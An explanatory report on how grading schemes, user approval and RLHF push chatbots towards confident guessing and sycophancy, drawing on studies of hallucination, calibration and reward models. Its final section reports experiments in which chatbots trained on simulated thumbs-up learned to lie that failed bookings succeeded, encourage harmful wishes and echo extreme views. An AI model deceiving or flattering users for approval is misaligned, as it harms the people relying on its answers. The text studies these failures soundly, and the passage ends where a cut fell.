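# How Pressure from Executives, Users and Investors Shapes AI Confidence and Release Speed

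## How chatbots are trained, graded and released

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and write answers one word or part of a word at a time. The companies that build these models decide during training which answers count as good. They depend on users who rate the product, executives who set targets and investors who pay for growth. Researchers have begun to ask whether this dependence makes models sound more confident than they should and agree too readily with users. A related question is whether it leads companies to release models sooner.

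*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher and the paper's first author. They told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. If a birthday is missing from the training text, a model that does not search the web can do little better than guess one date in 365.

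Suppose a user who wants to send a birthday card asks a chatbot for the date, and the chatbot guesses 15 June. The user is worse off than with an "I don't know", but unless they check the date, the reply looks like good service and may earn a thumbs-up. On a benchmark (a standard set of questions for comparing models) with binary grading, the guess earns 1/365 of a point on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A product team comparing two versions of the chatbot probably sees only totals, such as how many people pressed thumbs-up and how many came back the following week, and not whether the date was correct.

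### Training and release

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on the later stages of training, explains that a base model continues the user's text instead of answering it. Given a question about someone's birthday, it might well produce four more quiz questions.

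In supervised fine-tuning, developers teach the model to answer instructions by training it to imitate examples of good responses. For ChatGPT, these examples come from people and existing models, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The model then goes through reinforcement learning. It writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training algorithm makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. These ratings, called reward signals, can come from several sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Since nobody can read every response a model writes in training, developers usually train a reward model on those comparisons to predict what people would prefer. For mathematics and code, a program can check whether the answer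 matches or the software passes its tests. For open-ended tasks, developers now also write rubrics, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. Another AI model scores the response on each criterion, and the scores are combined into a single number. Clicks and reactions from the product's users can also serve as reward signals.

Developers usually want several things at once, so they give the signals weights. OpenAI's signals include whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weights matter as much as the choice of signals. In an invented example, correctness has a weight of 0.7 and user approval 0.3, and users give a confident date an average approval of 0.6 but an "I don't know" only 0.2. The guessed birthday then earns 0.7 × 1/365 + 0.3 × 0.6, or about 0.18, while the admission earns 0.3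 × 0.2, or 0.06. Training on this mixture would make guessing more common, almost entirely because of the approval scores. If the correctness score also took off half a point for each wrong date, the admission would score higher than the guess.

After training, a model still has to pass the company's checks. OpenAI described its checks in a May 2025 post. Staff test a candidate on questions in mathematics, coding and chat, experienced testers talk to it, and safety evaluations can block the launch. If the candidate looks promising, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which a small number of users get the new version, and staff compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. At the time, OpenAI measured hallucination mostly to track progress, and a poor result did not directly block a launch, but the company promised in the same post to change that.

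### What it means for a model to be overconfident

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) borrows an analogy from the statistician A. P. Dawid, in which it rains on about 70% of the days that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a well-calibrated model that gives ten answers, each with 90% confidence, should get about nine right.

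| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Right? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

A well-calibrated model would get about nine right. This one got six, so it is overconfident, with confidence 30 percentage points above its accuracy. Bad luck could produce the same table, but rarely, since a model that was right 90% of the time would get six or fewer out of ten about once in 78 tries. Researchers therefore use hundreds or thousands of answers. They group the answers by confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, which is 0.30 for the table.

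A model can have a low calibration error without being useful. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would have a calibration error of zero if it was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence.

The model wrote out the 90% in the table. It also internally computes a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D directly. Most users see neither number, only wording such as "definitely", "probably" or "I think", or a date with no hedge.

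The confidence number a model writes is only loosely connected to its internal confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 open models. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 would mean none. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a separation between them. In the models' internal activity, well-calibrated information about accuracy lies along one direction, and stated confidence lies along another at nearly a right angle to it. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) offers one explanation, which is that stated confidence is just more generated text. Training text is full of people expressing certainty, but it seldom records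 how often they were right.

Readers interpret a chatbot's tone in their own ways. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages how confident an AI model seemed when it used various hedges. The answers were ranges rather than single values, and they differed by language. Japanese readers, for example, took strongly worded answers as less certain than readers of the other six languages did. The researchers then tested 23 small and mid-sized models on multiple-choice questions. The models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by hedging words and then written percentages. In a smaller check without answer options, the hedges did better than the internal probabilities.

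The two studies disagree about whether stated confidence becomes better calibrated when developers tune a base model to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that calibration got worse, with an average error of 0.191 in the base models and 0.287 in the tuned models. Terranova and colleagues found that it improved. The difference may come partly from the set-up. Terranova and colleagues credit the improvement to the tuned models' ability to follow instructions and produce structured output, but Zhang and colleagues gave their base models two worked examples of the format, which would have removed much of the base models' disadvantage. Terranova and colleagues also found that tuning made internal probabilities less well calibrated. That fits older evidence from OpenAI's GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.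 A claim that training made a model overconfident is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers measured stated confidence or internal probabilities.

### Hallucination, sycophancy and abstention

A hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as fact, such as answering "15 June" when the correct date is different. Overconfidence is a pattern across many answers, so one hallucination does not prove it. Even a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong on about one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence.

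Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. If a model agrees when a user writes "It's 15 June, isn't it?" but answers differently when asked the date neutrally, its agreement is sycophantic and the date is also a hallucination. A chatbot can also be sycophantic without saying anything false, for example by encouraging a user to quit a job in anger. OpenAI used the word in this wider sense to describe its April 2025 GPT-4o update, which flattered users, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

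Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". It prevents hallucinations, but a model that always abstains helps no one. A model should abstain when asked for Kalai's birthday and still answer when asked for Einstein's, which is hard.

### From investors to the model

According to the argument that commercial pressure produces overconfidence and sycophancy, investors fund an AI company because they expect growth, and executives turn that expectation into targets, such as weekly users or revenue. Product teams then choose metrics they can measure quickly, such as thumbs-up rates or the share of users who return. Some of those metrics become reward signals, and some help decide whether a new model launches. Training on the reward signals changes how the model behaves.

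Each of these steps needs its own evidence, because the argument can fail at any one of them. For example, a team might track thumbs-down clicks because they are a good sign of bad answers, even if no executive is asking for growth.

The most direct evidence concerns training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained a chatbot on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can attach to its messages. The team chose hearts over other signals partly because they correlated with retention. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, then made three versions of the chatbot, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3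 on safety.

When the team gave the three versions to randomly chosen users, the version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts than the version with none, a small absolute change from about 1 message in 1,000 to 1.28. That version's tone became more cheerful, its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, because farewells tend to attract hearts. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so it offered little protection against cheerful errors. Because the versions differed only in that weight, the experiment is good evidence that a product metric can become a reward signal and change a model.

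Metrics can also influence launches. Han and colleagues recommend using the predicted rate of heart reactions from users, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, to decide whether to release a change. OpenAI has acknowledged that it released the April 2025 update because test users liked it, although some expert testers had felt that something was off.

Neither company's account mentions an investor, a revenue target or an instruction from an executive. Han and colleagues give a different motive, which is that hired annotators may not share the priorities of everyday users. Retention matters to a business, but the paper cannot establish how much it influenced the company. Internal messages, investor documents or court testimony might show this.

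Benchmarks add a second source of pressure that does not depend on investors. They affect hallucinations indirectly, because developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. A university laboratory with no investors would have the same reason to prefer a model that guesses.

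Rewards do not account for everything that training does. Anthropic has reported that training its model Claude on AI-written documents about Claude's principles, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved the model's behaviour, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model's better alignment to changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to how answers are graded in reinforcement learning.

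### Mistakes that need no bad reward

A rival explanation for confident errors is that the model lacks the information or ability to do better, whatever anyone rewards. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining can be expected to produce errors even when the training text contains none. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a missing one from the others. The confident tone may also come from pretraining, since reference books and obituaries give dates without hedging and a model trained to imitate them would probably do the same.

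Models sometimes give wrong answers even when they have the information they need. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three each time. The model receives the word in chunks rather than letters, which makes the letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. Other errors occur when models repeat mistakes from their training text, get questions unlike any they were trained on, or face problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

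Both explanations can apply to the same wrong answer, because a gap in the data makes the error likely and a reward for guessing keeps later training from removing it. To separate them, researchers have to start from one model, change only the reward and see whether the model's confidence changes. Meta's comparison of three versions came close to that design, but the team measured hearts, helpfulness, safety and tone, not whether the more popular versions also stated falsehoods confidently more often.

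## Theory: why grading and approval can reward a confident guess

Kalai and colleagues argue mathematically that rewards encourage guessing, in a preprint posted in September 2025 and a revised version published in *Nature* in April 2026. They start with errors that arise in pretraining, before developers apply any reward, and then explain why the usual way of grading models leaves many of those errors in place. Their argument is mostly about whether a model answers or abstains. How sure it sounds and how readily it agrees depend more on what human raters like, which a separate body of theory about RLHF covers.

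### Why pretraining leaves errors

Pretraining adjusts a model until the probabilities it gives to pieces of text match the training text as closely as possible. It isn't obvious that this should produce falsehoods if the training text contains none. A model could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know" or by only repeating documents from its training data, but it would then imitate language poorly, because language contains many facts and people keep adding new ones.

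Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a job that sounds easier, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid. Imagine a pile of plausible statements. Half are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can serve as the sorter. It calls a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. The theorem links the two jobs:

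error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, V/E is small because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, compares how often the model generates the statements it classifies as valid with how often they occur in real text.

The factor of two arises because the pile is half real text and half false statements. If the sorter accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/E, while its share of the pile is only half of 1/E. The model therefore writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the pile. The sorter can also reject true statements. Suppose the rejected ones make up 30% of real text, and so 15% of the pile. If δ is close to zero, about 30% of the model's output also falls below the cut-off. Nearly all of that output is false, because there are few true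 statements and each one below the cut-off has a tiny probability.

A model whose training data does not include Kalai's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore gets the true half of the pile wrong, for a sorting error of 50%. Here δ is zero, and the theorem gives a minimum writing error of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

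Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would improve its score on the training objective, so training tends to make that correction. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. It concerns how often the model produces certain text, not the confidence expressed in its answers. A model that outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text has a large δ, and the theorem then allows an error rate of zero.

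For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, researchers can also use the training data to estimate how many errors to expect. The method goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated how much a sample had missed by counting the things that appeared in it exactly once. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is roughly one in five. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

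The full theorem subtracts δ and corrections for chance and for the number of possible answers. For birthdays, the corrections come to about 2 percentage points with 100 million training examples but about 12 points with one million, so the 20% figure depends on a large training set. The theorem also assumes that each answer is random and can be written in only one way. In that simplified setting the estimate is nearly exact, because Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than about the share of facts seen once. They report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the relationship.

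The estimate is only a minimum. It is zero for country capitals, which appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get those wrong. But books and articles usually appear several times too, in references, CVs and publishers' pages, and models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest the model itself may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their clearest example of a poor model is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Whether the text is "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of" to predict the next word. It can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, so it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

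### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Later training removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that others survive because most benchmarks are scored like school exams with no penalty for a wrong answer.

Under binary grading, abstaining is never the best choice. Suppose a question has a finite list of possible answers and at least one of them is right. However unsure the model is, the chances it gives to the answers add up to at least 100%, so at least one answer must have a chance above zero. An answer's expected score is its chance of being right, and an abstention scores zero. The best guess therefore always has a higher expected score than "I don't know", even if the difference is only 1/365 of a point.

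The proof doesn't depend on how the model works. Web search and longer reasoning can help a model answer more questions correctly, but when the search finds nothing, a guess still has a higher expected score than an abstention. Better models would still face this problem because some questions have no findable answer.

Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and the results illustrate the effect. The last column shows the score recalculated with one point taken off for each wrong answer.

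| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Binary score | Score with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

The o4-mini model is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it answered more than three-quarters of the questions incorrectly. If each wrong answer loses a point, GPT-5-mini scores far higher, but both scores are negative, so a model that declined every question would outscore them both with a zero.

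Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common binary grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs, gives zero both for a faulty fix and for a response stating that no fix was found.

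The exception was WildBench, where another AI model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4 points for being unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations can get 5 or 6. AI graders also sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. The survey also leaves out tests that reward caution. The organisation behind one of the leaderboards runs hundreds of other tests, including a social bias test with many questions whose correct answer is that nobody can know. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Still, companies tend to advertise the headline scores, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included several of the surveyed benchmarks or close variants. This is why Kalai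 and colleagues doubt that another hallucination test would help much, since a model that abstains honestly would do well on the new test but score worse on all the others.

### Setting a price on wrong answers

The obvious fix is to deduct points for wrong answers. Some human exams do this, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and earlier versions of the American SAT. The size of the penalty determines how sure a test-taker should be before answering.

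Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence target between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling the pt terms leaves p > t. So with this penalty, a model should answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the target.

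| Confidence target t | Penalty for an error | Expected score of a 30% guess | Expected score of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The 30% guess is worth making under binary grading but not under the other grading schemes. The preprint misprints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds. The *Nature* version gives the correct value, 3.

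Examiners can get the same effect by giving t points for an abstention and nothing for an error. If "I don't know" earns 0.75, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure. These scores are a rescaled version of those in the table, and Kalai and colleagues used this form in their main experiment because they find it easier to understand. Both versions test only whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold. A proper scoring rule, which has its highest expected value when a forecaster reports its true probability, would test the stated confidence itself.

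Choosing t is hard because the harm from a wrong answer varies by question. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an acronym, where a made-up expansion does little harm, and an elevator's capacity limit, where an overestimate could be dangerous. Anthropic has used a "net score" that subtracts one point per error, which amounts to a target of 50%, but that target can't be justified for every question. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A question might end with a note that each error loses three points, or that only correct answers count and the model should make its best guess. A good model that is unsure can then abstain in the first case and guess in the second, much as students do when they know how an exam will be marked. An open rubric also allows one model to be the best at every target, whereas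 under a hidden rule the winner depends on a threshold that the examiners picked and the model had to guess.

### An experiment with open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal in February 2026 on four models that were then near the frontier. They first gave each model the SimpleQA questions as written. Then they added a simple method for catching hallucinations, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. They repeated both runs with the scoring rule printed in each question. Each cell in the table shows the score without the method, followed by the score with it.

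| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On the ordinary test, the method cut errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop it. With the rule stated, the method improved every score. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 once the question told it to guess, so its caution had been lowering its score on the ordinary test.

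The experiment is less decisive than it looks in the table. A method that can only turn answers into abstentions is bound to lower accuracy, whatever the model. When the stated rule was plain accuracy, the researchers changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, which accounts for the small gains in the middle column. The original method also improved scores when the researchers deducted a point per error without telling the models. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The experiment therefore supports using penalties more strongly than it supports announcing them, although announcing them did help. Without the method, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when told about the penalty and 0.05 when not told.

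With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero when they answered without the method. They would have scored higher by refusing every question, which is a clear sign of overconfidence. However, the researchers changed only the instructions and the answering procedure, and did not train any models. It is still a prediction that companies would build more cautious models if leaderboards adopted open rubrics.

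### How approval amplifies a confident tone

Binary grading gives a model a reason to answer but no reason to sound sure. A grader that checks only the date gives "probably 15 June" the same point as "15 June". Human raters read the whole reply, and if they even mildly prefer a confident tone, RLHF can make that tone a strong habit in the model.

In RLHF, developers usually want a model that earns high rewards without drifting too far from the model they started with, since a model that chases reward alone can end up writing strange text. The standard objective is the average reward minus β times a measure of the drift. That measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. A small β makes drifting cheap. Calculus gives the best solution, in which the logarithm of that ratio equals r/β plus a constant that is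 the same for every answer to the prompt. In other words,

new probability ∝ π0 × exp(r/β)

where π0 is the answer's probability under the starting model and r is its reward. The constant disappears when comparing two answers, so a reward gap between them multiplies their odds by exp(gap/β).

Suppose a model initially writes one confident answer for every four hedged ones, and raters' preference for confidence adds 0.5 to the reward of each confident answer, all else being equal. With β = 0.1, the odds of a confident answer grow by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. The odds rise from 1:4 to about 37:1, and the share of confident answers rises from 20% to 97%.

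The raters' preference for confident answers need not be strong. Developers commonly turn comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. A gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the confident answer about 62% of the time. This 62:38 preference becomes a 97:3 split in the model's answers. With β = 1, the same preference would raise the share of confident answers only from 20% to 29%, so the effect depends heavily on how hard developers optimise.

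Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to work out when training makes a model agree more with users who are wrong. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so a larger β there means stronger optimisation.) With light optimisation, agreement becomes more common if the reward model gives a higher average reward to answers that agree with these users than to answers that correct them.

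Under heavy optimisation, a model can learn to agree with users even when corrections earn more reward on average. In an invented example, every correction gets a reward of 1, while 99% of agreeing answers get 0 and the other 1% get 3, so corrections have a much higher average. With β = 1, training makes agreement rarer. With β = 0.1, which means heavier optimisation, the few agreeing answers with a reward of 3 become so much more likely that the model ends up agreeing almost always.

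The model's initial uncertainty also matters. Shapira and colleagues note that a model that almost never agrees with a false claim has little agreement to amplify, but this holds only if such agreement is extremely rare. With the factor of 148, a habit that appears in 1% of answers would grow to about 60%, while one that appears once in a million answers would still be very rare.

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap back to the raters, because the reward model learns its preferences from people. For each pair of an agreeing answer and a correcting one, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer agreement, then average over the pairs. If the average is above zero and the reward model fits the raters' choices well, it will favour agreement. The average depends on how strong the preference is in each pair, as well as on how many pairs favour agreement. If raters prefer agreement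 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 5% of the time in a tenth, the tenth pair outweighs the others and the reward model favours correction.

This bias can lead raters to favour agreement with either side of an issue, such as climate sceptics or climate activists, so collecting prompts from both sides won't remove it. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, since people who hold a mistaken belief may reward a reply that shares it. If this is right, thumbs-up clicks from users would be a riskier reward signal than ratings from independent annotators.

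They tested whether publicly available reward models favour agreement. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers got a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, so the correcting answers usually scored higher.

Next they had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of answers, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. That result is close to guaranteed, because choosing by a reward that favours agreement will tend to select agreement. But they had measured the reward gap on answers from a different model, so the result suggests that the gap also applies to this model's answers. They also report that a version of the model trained with RLHF was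 more sycophantic than the version before it.

One remedy that follows from the mathematics is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that there is a smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level, and that it changes the trained model as little as possible. If a bias towards agreement adds 0.5 to the reward for every agreeing answer, all else being equal, the penalty is also 0.5 and cancels it. In practice, developers would need to detect agreement reliably and know which users are wrong, and if they could always know that, they would have little need for human raters on factual questions.

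Rewards from a program that checks answers to mathematics problems don't depend on agreement or a confident tone, so they avoid the bias. They can still encourage guessing if the program is a binary grader, giving zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know".

### How much the theory explains

The grading argument is weakest in connecting benchmarks to a model's behaviour, because scores mostly affect models indirectly, through developers' choices of data, methods and finished models. Suppose two candidate models both know 600 of the answers on a 1,000-question test. The first abstains on the remaining 400, while the second guesses and gets 5% of them right. The second scores 62% and the first 60%, so the company may well keep the second. Repeated many times during development, such choices would favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues write that scores are "effectively optimized throughout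 LLM development", but they don't measure how strong this effect is.

If developers use right-or-wrong scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, the pressure to guess is much more direct. Every lucky guess makes the model more likely to guess again, and abstaining is never rewarded. The proof about binary grading applies here too, but it doesn't establish how many companies train this way or what other rewards they combine with these scores.

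The proof also doesn't predict how often a model will guess. It shows only that binary grading favors guessing, and other pressures can outweigh that. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the SimpleQA questions even though most leaderboards gave it no credit for doing so, and OpenAI still released it. In their 2025 summary, Kalai and colleagues also noted that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning.

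The pretraining result gives only a lower bound, and only for models that still match their training text. The RLHF formula gives an exact answer for a given reward gap and β, but it assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training has neither and that this could change the predicted effects. The jump from 20% to 97% therefore illustrates how amplification works but is not a forecast for any particular chatbot.

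Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, although some researchers have argued that it is inevitable in general. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything they didn't cover, but it would be a very limited chatbot. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that models that go beyond their training data must either produce some invalid statements or give up part of the range of valid ones. A company can therefore always reduce hallucinations by accepting more abstentions, but it also has to keep the users who wanted an answer.

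## Training experiments: what models learn from human approval

The theory predicts that if raters even mildly prefer confident or agreeable answers, training on their ratings will make such answers much more common. Researchers have tested this by checking which answers reward models score highly, and by training models towards a particular goal and comparing them with the originals. They mostly trained small open models, and in several experiments an AI model took the place of the human rater.

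### What reward models score highly

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined whether Anthropic's training data favored responses that agreed with the user. The data recorded which of two responses people had found more helpful. GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model using these labels predicted people's choices correctly 71% of the time. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, but even the strongest feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by only about six percentage points.

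The researchers then examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 misconceptions, they compared its scores for a reply that convincingly agreed with the user, a bare correction, and a correction that explained the mistake. The agreeing reply scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

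The 95% figure probably exaggerates the bias. The agreeing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the bare correction gave no details, so the reward model may have been rewarding detail as much as agreement. The 45% figure is more informative, although the agreeing reply still had the advantage of being picked from 4,096 attempts.

A preference in the reward model doesn't settle what happens when developers optimise against it. Sharma and colleagues tested this as Shapira and colleagues did, by keeping the highest-scoring of N responses, a method called best-of-N sampling. They measured three behaviours:

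- praising a text more when the user says they like it (feedback sycophancy)
- changing a factual answer to fit the user's belief (answer sycophancy)
- repeating a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong poet (mimicry sycophancy)

In best-of-N sampling with the reward model, answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as N rose to 32. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training probably contributed too. Sharma and colleagues also made a second version of the reward model by inserting a request for truthful answers into the conversation it scored. Best-of-N sampling with this version consistently gave less sycophantic responses than with the original. The original was therefore more favourable to sycophancy than it needed to be, even where it reduced sycophancy overall.

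Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran a similar test for confidence. They took answers from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to the end of each. Two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, which was between 7 and 10 in one and between 0 and 3 in the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad.

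Leng and colleagues also found that models' stated confidence on a set of common-sense questions varied widely before RLHF and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards. When they trained versions of Llama 3 and Mistral themselves, ordinary RLHF made calibration worse across six sets of questions, although accuracy generally improved.

The reward for high numbers may not have caused the overconfidence. The prompts in the ordinary training runs didn't ask for a confidence score, so the reward model had few such numbers to reward. A preference for a generally assured tone might explain the change, but the experiment didn't test this separately.

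### Training on simulated thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots directly on approval. They used simulated users because repeatedly releasing such chatbots to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another copy of it played most of the users and rated the conversations, except in one setting where GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings. After each round, the researchers treated especially well-rated conversations as thumbs-up and especially badly rated ones as thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation to make replies like those in the well-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the badly rated ones less likely. This method suits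 thumbs-up data because it needs only a verdict on a single reply, not a comparison of two. The updated chatbot then talked to more users, and the researchers repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

The experiment covered four settings with 128,000 different opening situations.

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out the risks |
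| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a harmful act | A pleasant experience after the user went ahead | To play down the harm, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the booking setting, users couldn't see that the booking tool had returned an error. They tended to give the chatbot a bad rating if it told them, so it could get better ratings by lying, at least until they tried to travel and discovered the problem.

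The original chatbot seldom gave harmful replies, but they became common within a few rounds of training. The same thing happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Safety training had made harmful replies rare, but not rare enough to prevent later training from amplifying them.

An obvious objection is that the researchers found bad behaviour because they built users who reward it. Williams and colleagues partly accept this and call their advice setting unrealistic, so they repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users were independent and rated sound advice highly, while the rest, who were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, rated encouragement highly. A short background description hinted at each user's character.

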